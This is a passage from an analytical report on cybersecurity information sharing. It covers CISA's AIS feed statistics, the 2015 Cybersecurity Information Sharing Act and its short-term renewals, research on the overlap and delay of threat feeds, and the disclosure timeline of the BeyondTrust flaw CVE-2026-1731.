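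Most of the fall in indicators came from the loss of that one federal source. A blog post by SANS, a security training organisation, describes a handover between two federal partners. The outgoing partner shared about 9 million indicators in 2021, and its successor shared 16,697 in 2022. The AIS total fell by about 2.2 million in 2021 and 9.1 million in 2022, so the handover accounts for nearly all of the 2022 fall and about four-fifths of the fall from 2020 to 2022.

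The handover explains almost none of the fall in participants, because their number dropped from 304 to 150 during 2021, when the outgoing partner was still sending its 9 million indicators. CISA's decision to stop promoting AIS in May 2022 also came too late to explain that drop, although its outreach may have been poor before then. As about 150 participants left in 2021, the feed lost 2.2 million indicators, a small fraction of what it lost when a single large source stopped contributing.

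SANS accepts that the fall in volume is hard to dispute but objects to the conclusions the inspector general drew from it. It argues that the auditors treated AIS as CISA's only means of quickly warning companies and judged it mainly by how much data it carried. They did not examine whether AIS had prevented or limited any attacks. CISA was also publishing a list of vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting and issuing advisories on foreign state-backed hackers, both of which give more context than an indicator alone.

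Other auditors' findings partly support the objection. The inspectors general of the intelligence agencies and six departments jointly concluded that sharing had improved in 2021 and 2022, according to MeriTalk, even as AIS lost most of its volume. They reached the same conclusion about 2023 and 2024 in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). That report lists many channels besides AIS, including FBI alerts to companies, an Energy Department programme that collects indicators from devices at the edges of networks, and an automated feed for financial firms that the Treasury started in May 2024. The Treasury did not use AIS to receive indicators.

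The joint audits, however, mostly checked whether agencies had followed the Act's requirements, not whether defenders were safer. SANS is right that throughput is a poor measure of a warning system. If the 9 million lost indicators had been stopping many attacks, somebody should have noticed when they disappeared, but none of these audits looked for such an effect. The Multi-State ISAC's experience with large federal sources that added little is a reason to doubt that the loss did much harm.

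### The recovery of 2024

AIS carried about 10.3 million indicators in 2024, almost ten times as many as the year before. Most came from one cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passes on data from its own customers. DHS OIG found that the platform supplied 83% of the federal collection and 89% of the collection open to all participants.

Those shares come to about 4.4 million indicators in each collection, which suggests that the platform put the same indicators in both. If so, the year's total counts them twice. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, compared with 1.1 million in 2023. The other participants may therefore have shared roughly 40% more, far less than the tenfold increase in the overall total. AIS had also become dependent on a single source again, two years after losing the last one.

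Participation hardly recovered. There were 105 participants in 2024, 18 federal and 87 non-federal. AIS reaches more defenders than this, because a single participant could represent thousands of organisations. Some participants are sharing centres, and some commercial products also pass on its indicators.

The collection open to everyone received nearly 5 million indicators in 2024, or about one every six seconds. No security team could read them all, so recipients have to rely on software to choose which ones to use. CISA officials said that participants worried less about the volume than about finding the indicators relevant to their own sector. Some security devices can store only a limited number of indicators, so a hospital that fills its firewall with addresses used against banks may have no room for the ones used against hospitals.

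DHS OIG asked 135 AIS participants for their opinions of the feed, and only 10 replied, all of them private organisations. Those it interviewed found the feed useful. That is weak evidence, since a company that ignores the feed is unlikely to answer questions about it. The auditors also checked 34 unclassified indicators and judged that CISA had shared them in good time. Defenders would learn much more from a measurement of how many hours pass between the first sighting of a threat and protection at the recipients.

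AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. Shortly before the 2015 Act was due to expire, CISA officials could not show the auditors an approved plan for AIS after that date. The agency replied that it had no immediate plans to close AIS even if the Act expired, and promised to finish evaluating its costs and benefits by 30 June 2026. If AIS continues, officials intend to make it part of a larger exchange called Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, which would also work with commercial threat feeds.

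### What the 2015 Act protects

The Ohio hospital's lawyers might object to sending the record. Patients could sue if the hospital's logs reveal something about them. Comparing notes with rival hospitals could look like collusion, and a journalist might use freedom-of-information laws to get whatever the hospital tells the government. In a later lawsuit over the breach, the other side could argue that the hospital gave up the right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential when it shared its findings.

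The Act deals with each of these fears. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), an article by a US law firm, lists its main protections:

- Companies that share threat information with one another do not break competition law by doing so.
- They are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes, or for disclosing personal information related to a threat.
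- Freedom-of-information and open-records laws do not apply to what they share.
- They do not lose legal privilege or trade-secret protection over it.
- Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

In *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein explains that the Act overrides conflicting state laws and applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of law". A company's lawyers therefore don't have to search every privacy statute in fifty states for one that forbids sending an indicator. The company is protected only if it follows the Act's procedures, which include removing unrelated personal information.

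Legal protection makes reporting cheaper but not profitable. In the previous chapter's example of ten banks, reporting an attack cost a bank $20,000, partly in legal advice. If the Act cut this to $5,000, a bank would still be $5,000 better off staying silent, unless its report earned help or goodwill worth at least that much. This may be why the Act seems to matter more in sharing centres, whose members know and help one another, than in AIS, where recipients do not learn who sent an indicator.

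Auditors have generally viewed the Act favourably. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short review by the audit office that serves Congress, found that policies and actions under the Act had helped the government and others share information. It noted that before the Act, organisations outside the federal government had no ready way to share threat information. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies on such matters and so has reason to stress legal risk, credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that attacked US telecoms networks. Neither source shows how much companies would have shared without the Act.

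### Two lapses and a series of short extensions

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. A renewal was in progress when the government shut down, and the Act lapsed. A funding law revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed for a few more days until President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. Wiley Rein describes that extension as retroactive to the original expiry date, but a company deciding in October whether to share could not have known it would be.

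That extension ran to 30 September 2026. Shortly before the deadline, Congress postponed the expiry again, to 11 December, in a bill to keep the government funded. The Senate approved the bill by 90 votes to 6, and the House then passed it by 370 to 48, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that a longer renewal otherwise has support from both parties. Industry groups have urged Congress to renew the Act, partly because they say Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on its protections.

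The House's annual defence bill would renew the Act until 2035. The provision would also require the government to keep a system for sharing indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations have asked congressional leaders to keep the provision in the final version. But the Senate has not begun debating its own defence bill, after a vote to proceed failed on 14 July. Charles Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, which are unrelated to indicator sharing. Without another extension, the Act will expire on 11 December.

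The first lapse was a rough test of how much sharing depends on the Act. Its effect on sharing "appears to have been limited", according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, which gives no figures. If that is right, most companies kept sharing without the protection. They may have expected Congress to restore it soon, and they already had agreements, software and working relationships in place. Information they had shared before the lapse also remained protected. A longer lapse might reduce sharing more, since a company willing to take a small legal risk for six weeks might not take it for years.

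AIS lost more than half its participants and 93% of its volume between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was fully in force, so legal protection alone isn't enough to keep a sharing system going. In 2021, about nine-tenths of the indicators came from a federal partner, which didn't need a law protecting private companies from lawsuits. By 2024 most came from a private platform, so a long lapse in the Act could now damage AIS more than it would have in 2021. CISA officials expected volume to fall if the Act expired.

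### Talking to the government without a shield

The Act covers indicators and defensive measures, but companies and officials also need to discuss things that may be neither, such as which power stations would be hardest to restart after an attack. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council used to give them a forum for this. It also had a working group on threat sharing, which DHS OIG credited with helping CISA discuss threats with companies and state and local bodies.

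A new council, ANCHOR-CI, has replaced that forum but lacks its liability shield. Renewing the 2015 Act would not fully restore that protection, because sharing indicators is only a small part of what happens at such meetings. A company's lawyers may let its computers send domain names to AIS but still tell its engineers to say as little as possible in meetings with officials and competitors. That would be a serious loss, because participants have complained for years that AIS lacks context, which an engineer who saw the attack is often the best person to supply.

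## What measurements of threat feeds show about overlap and delay

The auditors who reviewed AIS counted its indicators but did not measure what share of attacks it caught or how late it caught them. Academic researchers have tried to measure both for other feeds by comparing the contents of many feeds. Some of these are free public lists, and others are subscriptions sold by security companies, which gather indicators from their customers' networks and their own investigations.

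### Overlap, coverage and delay in two small feeds

One feed's overlap with another is the share of its indicators that the other also lists. If feed A lists 60 malicious addresses, feed B lists 40, and six are on both, A's overlap with B is 6/60, or 10%, and B's overlap with A is 6/40, or 15%. Together the feeds list 94 different addresses.

A feed's coverage is the share of the indicators it is meant to list that it actually lists. If 400 addresses were launching attacks at the time, A covers 15% of them, B covers 10%, and the two together cover 23.5%. Anyone with both feeds can calculate their overlap, but calculating coverage requires the total number of attacking addresses, which nobody knows.

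Delay is hard to measure for a similar reason. If A lists an address on Monday and B lists it on Thursday, B has a relative delay of three days and A has none, even if attacks from the address began a month earlier. Absolute delay is measured from the start of the attack, which the feeds do not record. Neither figure includes the time a recipient takes to load the indicator and block it, which is part of the delay L in the model.

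### Most indicators appear in only one feed

For *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. Their sources included public blacklists, an exchange that Facebook ran for hundreds of organisations, and a paid platform that repackages more than a hundred other feeds. They sorted the address feeds by advertised threat type to avoid comparing a list of spammers with a list of password guessers.

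Even within a category, the feeds shared few entries. Among addresses that scan the internet for weak points, 73% appeared in only one feed, as did 88% of those that try to guess passwords and over 97% of those involved in spam, botnets, malware or attempts to exploit software flaws. Facebook's malware feed contained 944,257 file hashes, and more than 99.99% of them appeared in none of the other seven hash feeds.

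Small feeds listed addresses that the large ones lacked. One malware feed had only 865 addresses, compared with 234,470 in the largest, but 61% of those 865 were in no other malware feed. Li and colleagues compared 43 of the address feeds with data from 2016 and found that many had grown or shrunk enormously, but overlap was low in both periods.

Most of these feeds were free or cheap, but *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared expensive ones from two market leaders. Services of this kind cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and the companies that sell them usually forbid customers to show the data to outsiders. The researchers had access because one of them worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both.

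The second vendor's feed contained 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators, while the first vendor's feed contained only 1.3% of the second's. Less than 1% of either vendor's indicators appeared in any of four large open feeds. The vendors might have been following different attackers, so Bouwman and colleagues also looked at 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track. On average, 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for a group appeared in both vendors' feeds, depending on the type of indicator, and the highest figure for any group was 21%.

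Some of that gap may come from errors in matching hacking groups across vendors, because each vendor invents its own names and the researchers relied on one expert's table to translate them. They also had only the parts of each vendor's service that this organisation had bought. But an error in the table could not explain the low overlap between vendors across all the indicators they had.

### Two explanations for low overlap

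Two feeds can have low overlap whether together they catch most attacks or miss most of them. If feed A watches attacks on banks and feed B watches attacks on hospitals, each may catch nearly everything in its own area, and a defender with both feeds is well protected. But if attackers used so many addresses that each feed caught only a small, random handful, the two feeds together would still miss most attacks.

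Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If 15% of the second catch carries a mark, they infer that they marked about 15% of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on the example feeds. B is the second catch, and six of its 40 addresses, or 15%, are on A. If A therefore lists 15% of all attacking addresses, the total is

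$$\hat{N} = \frac{|A| \times |B|}{|A \cap B|} = \frac{60 \times 40}{6} = 400$$

and the 94 addresses on the two feeds cover 23.5% of it.

The estimate assumes that the feeds are independent, meaning that an address on A is as likely as any other to be on B. An attacker who probes everybody will probably end up on both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Feeds that monitor different victims will share fewer addresses than independent feeds would, which makes the estimate too high. For example, if there were only 100 attacking addresses, independent feeds of this size would share 24. An overlap of six would then mean that the feeds specialise, and together they would cover 94% of the addresses.

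Adding feed B gives a user of feed A 34 new addresses in both cases, so pooling is worthwhile whichever explanation is right. But the combined feeds still miss six attacking addresses in one case and 306 in the other.

If the two paid vendors' feeds were independent, the same calculation suggests that together they covered about 14% of the indicators they were looking for. This estimate is an illustration, not a finding of Bouwman and colleagues. The vendors may have customers in different countries, and each may detect the same group's activity against its own customers, in which case the true coverage would be higher.

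A count of attackers made independently of the feeds would settle the question, and Li and colleagues had close to that for scanning. They used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses, where almost any incoming traffic is suspicious. They counted an outside address as a scanner if it contacted at least 25 of these addresses on the same port within five minutes.

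In three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanners. The nine scanning feeds together listed 425,286 addresses in that period, of which 363,799 were among the telescope's scanners. The pooled feeds covered less than 2% of the scanners, so for scanning the pessimistic explanation is much closer to the truth. The telescope seems to have missed little, because it recorded about 85% of the addresses the feeds listed.

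The 2% figure somewhat exaggerates the danger, because many of the missing scanners were small and one infected computer can count several times if its address changes. The feeds covered a larger share of the scanners that probed more widely, but still only about 10% of those that contacted over 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

The telescope is no help in answering the question for targeted attacks, because an attacker who is after a particular bank has no reason to contact unused addresses. Specialisation probably matters more for these attacks. About half of the hashes that Li and colleagues sampled from Facebook's malware feed belonged to files that VirusTotal had scanned with dozens of antivirus programs, none of which flagged them as malicious. Some of these files may be harmless, but Li and colleagues suggest that many are malware aimed at Facebook's users, such as malicious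 browser extensions. A feed that catches them adds something other companies would miss.

### The volunteers who pooled what others already had

Pooling does little good if members copy from the same sources. In spring 2020, security workers formed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to stop criminals exploiting the pandemic. It grew to more than 4,000 members and published a free blocklist. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, found that the coalition mostly collected indicators that the security industry already had. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on the blocklist when the coalition listed them.

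The coalition's safeguards against mistakes were partly responsible. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the coalition ran each indicator through products from about 70 security companies. An indicator went straight onto the blocklist if at least ten products flagged it, and volunteers checked indicators flagged by five to nine. Like the opinion scores in AIS, these rules worked against whoever found a malicious domain first. False alarms were rare, but many domains that members submitted never reached the list.

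Between 1.4% and 3.6% of the blocklist was related to COVID-19. Existing systems knew only 25.1% of those domains when they were listed. The volunteers therefore added most with their COVID-19 domains, while the larger pool of general phishing domains mainly duplicated others' work.

### How late the feeds are

Li and colleagues also used the telescope to measure delay in the scanning feeds. For most of these feeds, the median address appeared one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and for one feed the median was almost nine days. But every scanning feed listed more than 2% of its addresses before the telescope recorded them, and for two feeds the share was over 10%.

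Scanners are unusually easy to catch early because they contact so many machines. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, studied 17 open feeds for 14 months and seven more for seven months, and found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them.

Paying more does not seem to get customers much earlier warnings. When both of the expensive vendors listed an indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average. The comparison uses only 44 shared indicators, 16 of which appeared first with one vendor and 28 with the other. It also excludes indicators that only one vendor listed.

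Kodituwakku and colleagues measured delay from the public disclosure of a software flaw. They followed six critical flaws from 2023 across 16 providers, recording when each new malicious address or domain tied to a flaw appeared. The 30-day wait for MOVEit was the longest.

| Software with the flaw | Days from disclosure to first indicators | Indicators eventually published | Share in the first batch |
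|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit Transfer | 30 | 149 | 44% |
| Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile | 12 | 23 | 78% |
| Barracuda Email Security Gateway | 8 | 31 | 38% |
| Axis License Plate Verifier | 3 | 16 | 68% |
| Metabase | 2 | 63 | 79% |
| PaperCut | 2 | 18 | 39% |

For several of the flaws, few indicators appeared at first, then a burst, and then new ones trickled in for weeks. Kodituwakku and colleagues compare this pattern to an epidemic. A defender who downloaded the Barracuda indicators only on the first day would have missed more than 60% of them.

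These figures could be too high or too low. An address can be in a feed for weeks, and a firewall can block it all that time, before anyone connects it to a particular flaw. But disclosure is a late starting point if attackers were already using the flaw. Kodituwakku and colleagues also use "coverage" to mean the share of eventually published indicators that had appeared by a given day, which always reaches 100% even if every provider missed many attacks. Most of the researchers work for Centripetal Networks, a security company, and their advice to draw on many providers would benefit companies that sell intelligence.

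In the model's starting case, raising the delay from one day to three increases unprotected strikes from about 6,980 to 8,900. A 20-day delay makes the warning useless because the attacker reaches all 10,000 defenders in just over four days. If the attacker struck only once an hour, it would hit 480 defenders in 20 days, and the same warning could still protect many of the rest.

A pool can list each indicator as soon as its fastest member does, but this speeds up warnings only for indicators that more than one member finds. Because most indicators appear on only one feed, a pool mainly gives its members warnings they would otherwise never have received.

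### What organisations do with the feeds

A 2019 Ponemon Institute survey of 1,908 IT and security professionals in North America and Britain, cited by Bouwman and colleagues, found that organisations combine 7.7 sources of threat intelligence on average. TechTarget reports that in a Ponemon survey from the same year, 85% of companies considered threat intelligence an important part of their security, but only 41% said they used it effectively to reduce risk. These are respondents' opinions of their own work, and nobody checked them against the companies' systems.

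For *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals in the Netherlands and Japan whose organisations buy intelligence. Thirteen used it to detect attacks on their networks. Half used it to decide which alerts to handle first, and four used it to hunt for intruders who had not set off an alarm. The sample is small and includes only paying customers, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

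Organisations that use a feed for detection don't all block traffic automatically. One may set its firewall to refuse every address on the feed, which protects it within minutes of an indicator's arrival, while another uses the same feed to raise an alert that an analyst reads in the morning. The thirteen who used intelligence for detection include both kinds of user, and neither the interviews nor the Ponemon figures show how many organisations let a feed block traffic without a person checking.

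Errors in the feeds give organisations good reason to be careful. Li and colleagues could not check every address, so they looked for ones that were plainly wrong or that no company would want to block. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 listed addresses belonging to very popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. One paid malware feed listed 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks. These networks host many websites on shared machines, so blocking one malicious site's address can cut off many legitimate ones. Griffioen and colleagues likewise found that blocking the addresses on open feeds can cause a great deal of collateral damage.

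Old entries also cause trouble, because an address used in an attack last month may now belong to an innocent customer. In a survey that Kodituwakku and colleagues cite, 46% of respondents were unhappy with how feeds removed expired indicators. Only 52% were satisfied with how quickly new intelligence arrived.

The customers interviewed mostly dealt with these problems by choosing small, carefully edited feeds. They worried far more about wasting their analysts' time than about missing attacks, and only three mentioned price. The head of security operations at an internet provider said one paid source had "negative value" because his team spent so much time on its false alarms. Few organisations tested their feeds systematically. A research manager said his analysts judged a source by whether they felt comfortable with it.

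Preferring a small feed can be sensible. Suppose one feed covers 10% of attacks and analysts act on 90% of its warnings, while a larger feed covers 40% but produces so many false alarms that they act on only 20%. The small feed gives them a chance to stop 9% of attacks and the large one 8%. But analysts notice every false alarm and may never find out about an attack their feed missed, so they could easily think that a feed covering 10% of attacks covers most of them.

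## From a discovered flaw to a patched machine: the vulnerability disclosure system

Threat feeds depend on attackers leaving traces. But a researcher may find a software vulnerability before any attacker does, so the warning can start without a victim noticing anything, and the software's maker can fix the flaw before anyone is hurt. The fix stops every attacker who relies on that flaw, whatever address they attack from, so the transfer in the first chapter's model is close to 1.

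A public warning about a flaw also reaches attackers, so most finders and vendors follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, and both sides keep it secret while the vendor prepares a patch. This period of secrecy is called the embargo, and when it ends they publish the flaw. Finders usually set a time limit so that a vendor cannot delay a patch for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for undiscovered flaws, gives vendors 90 days.

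### One flaw from private report to public warning

BeyondTrust, which had struggled to make Okta listen to a warning in 2023, received one itself in January 2026 about Remote Support, a product that technicians use to control computers remotely. AI agents run by the security company Hacktron had found that anyone who could reach a Remote Support system over the internet could run commands on it without logging in. *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust* (Jaiswal and Pedhapati, 2026) reports that the agents used variant analysis, a search for flaws similar to known ones. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers probe, exploit newly patched BeyondTrust RCE flaw (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026), Chinese state-backed hackers had used a very similar flaw to breach the US Treasury in 2024.

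BeyondTrust confirmed the flaw, CVE-2026-1731, on the day Hacktron reported it, and the embargo lasted six days. The table shows what happened after that. Many of its dates come from the full record published by GCVE (2026), an open vulnerability database.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Hacktron reports the flaw, and BeyondTrust reserves a CVE number | −6 |
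| 2 February | BeyondTrust finishes patching the systems it hosts for customers | −4 |
| 6 February | BeyondTrust publishes its advisory and the CVE record | 0 |
| 10 February | Rapid7, a security company, publishes working exploit code; at least one group has attacked by about now | 4 |
| 13 February | CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited flaws; about six groups have attacked by now | 7 |
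| 16 February | Deadline for US federal agencies to act | 10 |
| 4 June | The flaw enters the European list of exploited flaws | 118 |

The CVE number lets a bulletin, a scanner and a patch identify the same flaw. MITRE runs the catalogue, but hundreds of companies and other bodies may assign numbers for their own products. BeyondTrust is one of them, so it could reserve a number on 31 January and fill in the public record a week later.

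NIST, the US standards institute, copies CVE records into its National Vulnerability Database, which took 27 minutes for this flaw. NIST's analysts then enrich the record by adding a severity score, the type of flaw and a machine-readable list of affected versions. A hospital's inventory program can compare that list with the software the hospital runs. Without the list, somebody has to read the advisory and check. NIST scored this flaw 9.8 out of 10, and BeyondTrust had scored it 9.9 on a newer version of the same scale.

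Many organisations use a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks their machines for known flaws, to find out what they need to patch. The scanner's maker has to write a rule for each new flaw. Rapid7 released its rule on 9 February, according to the anonymous website codexcg (2026). The website gives the same date for Rapid7's technical analysis, but Help Net Security dates that analysis to 10 February, so the rule may also have come out a day later.

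CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used, and federal agencies must deal with each one by a deadline, which was three days for this flaw. CISA also judged that attackers were already exploiting the flaw, that they could automate the attack, and that success would give them total control.

### Attackers moved as fast as the warnings

Google's threat researchers saw one group exploit the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The attackers stole data and installed remote-control programs and cryptocurrency miners. CISA later updated its entry on the flaw because criminals were using it in ransomware attacks, as SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Attacks* reports.

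BeyondTrust's CVE record appeared late on a Friday afternoon, US Eastern time, so two of the first four days were a weekend. Canada's government issued a notice on Monday, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026). Health-ISAC's bulletin, which the American Hospital Association republished as *H-ISAC TLP White Vulnerability Bulletin* (2026), is dated Wednesday. CERT-Renater, the incident-response team for French universities, sent out its *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN155* (2026) on Thursday, and the note mostly copies BeyondTrust's own advisory. A hospital that relied on its sharing centre may therefore have heard about the flaw after the first attacks, while one that subscribed to BeyondTrust's advisories could have known on Friday.

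CISA's entry came later still. An agency that patched on the last permitted day could have been open to attack for six days. The entry helped organisations that were slow to patch see that this one was urgent, but it came too late to be an early warning. Help Net Security advised organisations that still hadn't patched by 13 February to assume that someone had broken in.

BeyondTrust's cloud customers did much better. Jaiswal and Pedhapati found about 11,000 Remote Support systems exposed to the internet, about 8,500 of them hosted by customers themselves. BeyondTrust had patched the other 2,500 or so four days before the flaw became public, and the customers using them did not have to do anything. In the model, that is 100% uptake and a delay that ends before the attack begins. None of the sharing centres or feeds in the earlier chapters comes close to this.

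Customers who hosted their own systems could also get the patch automatically if they had subscribed to updates. The others had to install it by hand, and those with very old versions had to upgrade first. The 8,500 figure includes both kinds of customer, so fewer needed to act.

An attacker may have known about the flaw before any of this. Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company, writes that the flaw was reportedly not exploited before a fix was available (as a "zero-day"). But *CISA Flags BeyondTrust RCE as Used in Ransomware Attacks*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that BeyondTrust later acknowledged activity dating to 31 January. Hacktron reported the flaw that same day, so the activity could have been a researcher's test.

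### How long defenders have

Mandiant, now part of Google, estimates how long after a patch's release attackers start using the flaw it fixes. The average for 2025 was about minus seven days, meaning that attackers started about a week before the patch came out, according to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports. Some coverage omits the minus sign, including Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*, which gives the 2025 figure as seven days and so implies that defenders had a week to patch.

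Prompt patching can still prevent attacks when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. Suppose attackers start exploiting two flaws 60 and 10 days before their patches, and three others 5, 10 and 20 days after theirs. The average is −7 days, yet a defender who patched within four days would have been in time for three of the five. The real proportion is lower but growing. Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025, about eight of them zero-days. In the first eight months of 2026 it counted 18 a month, of which 11 were zero-days. The share of n-days, which attackers exploit only after disclosure, therefore rose from roughly a quarter to almost two-fifths.

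Figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, look much less alarming. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack on an exploited flaw was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days a year earlier. A few flaws that attackers used months before the patch can pull an average below zero, but they have little effect on a median. VulnCheck's figure also differs because it counts from disclosure and covers a different set of flaws. Both companies find that attackers are getting faster.

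Defenders often need weeks to patch a flaw. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of exploited flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, over the year. The median fix took 32 days. The first group to attack BeyondTrust's customers needed at most four days.

A 32-day wait isn't always too long. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and found that attackers reached about 200 flaws within a month of disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. If both counts describe the same flaws, an organisation that takes 32 days would be too late for about 40% of them. It would still beat the first attacker to most of the rest, which is better than the negative average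 suggests.

Part of the delay comes from deciding what to fix. In a survey by ProjectDiscovery, a security company, nearly half of the teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees shelved or closed reported flaws without fully checking them, citing lack of time. Of those teams, 57% said at least three-quarters of the reports they did check were genuine. These figures come from a vendor and include flaws found in an organisation's own tests as well as published ones.

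A late patch can also create false confidence, because it fixes the flaw without removing attackers who have already used it to get in. In September 2026, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Citrix's NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic, Mandiant's technology chief Charles Carmakal urged customers to look for intruders before patching. He warned that patching alone might not remove them, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

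### Few flaws attract attackers

Organisations would patch faster if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would exploit, because they could leave the rest for later. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and AI tools contributed to the increase. It saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the year's flaws, or about 141 out of 61,000.

Jay Gazlay, who handles vulnerability management at CISA, gives similar advice. "Most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored," he told a conference in October 2026, according to MeriTalk. He urged agencies to start with flaws that attackers already exploit and with systems that face the internet. Under that rule, CVE-2026-1731 would have been a priority on the day of disclosure, a week before CISA listed it, because the affected systems were online and an attacker needed no password. To apply the rule, an organisation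 had to know which of its systems ran Remote Support, which is why Gazlay also asks agencies to keep complete inventories.

The figure of 0.23% is probably too low. It covers only the attacks that Google's researchers saw, and attackers had had little time to exploit the flaws disclosed in August. VulnCheck's overall rate is about 1%. However, the 0.23% figure could also be too high in one respect, because cloud providers often fix flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number, as ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) explains. Those flaws are left out of the total, and most of them presumably do no harm.

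Sources also differ on whether exploitation is rising. Google's monthly average went up by about 70%, but CISA's catalogue showed no increase by late July, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Timing explains some of the gap. Google saw 22 zero-days in August alone, and without that month its 2026 average would be about nine, barely above the eight of 2025. The growth in exploited n-days is harder to explain this way. CISA adds a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy, so its catalogue may miss some that Google counts.

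### A catalogue and a database under strain

In April 2025 the CVE catalogue nearly lost its funding. MITRE runs it under a contract with the US government, and on 15 April it warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it at the last moment, for eleven months. If the contract had lapsed, old records would have survived, and companies with reserved CVE numbers could have kept using them for a while. After that, new flaws would have had no common name, and a hospital might not have realised that a bulletin, a scanner alert and a patch all referred to the same flaw.

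Members of the board responded by announcing a CVE Foundation, which they hoped could end the programme's dependence on a single government. The catalogue continued after the extension ended, and by August 2026 it was publishing more than 10,000 records a month. Europe has meanwhile built alternatives, so the BeyondTrust flaw now has three names: CVE-2026-1731, GCVE-0-2026-1731 and EUVD-2026-5559. Having several catalogues reduces the damage if one fails, but somebody has to keep the names matched. Otherwise they can cause the kind of confusion that Bouwman and colleagues encountered with vendors' names for hacking groups.

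The problem with NIST's database has been a backlog. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back its enrichment of new records, and thousands piled up without severity scores or lists of affected versions. Its analysts later returned to their old pace, but new flaws kept arriving faster than they could process them. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritizes flaws that are in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, in software that federal agencies use, or in software that the government classes as critical. Other flaws still appear in the database but may wait indefinitely for analysis.

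This is a sensible way to allocate scarce analysts when so few flaws are ever exploited. It helps less if a school uses software that no federal agency uses, because a flaw in that software may not be fully analyzed until attackers have exploited it at other schools. Until then, the school depends on the vendor's own data. BeyondTrust's CVE record included a severity score and the affected versions when it first appeared, so an automated tool could have used it without waiting for NIST. When a vendor publishes a vague record, its customers have to work out these details themselves.

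### The European duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty covers nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

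The duty would probably have changed little for BeyondTrust's customers. Researchers confirmed publicly on 12 February that attackers were exploiting the flaw, and CISA listed it a day later. Defenders would have learned nothing new from a confidential report to a European authority at about the same time. The Act would also not have applied when Hacktron reported the flaw in January, unless BeyondTrust already knew of an attack.

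The Act's reporting rule should matter more when a vendor learns privately that attackers are using a flaw it hasn't yet fixed. Before the Act, the vendor could wait until its patch was ready before telling anyone. Now it has 24 hours to tell the authorities, and national teams can help protect essential services in the meantime. But a platform that collects reports of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for spies. The Act lets authorities delay passing on a report when sharing it would be too risky.

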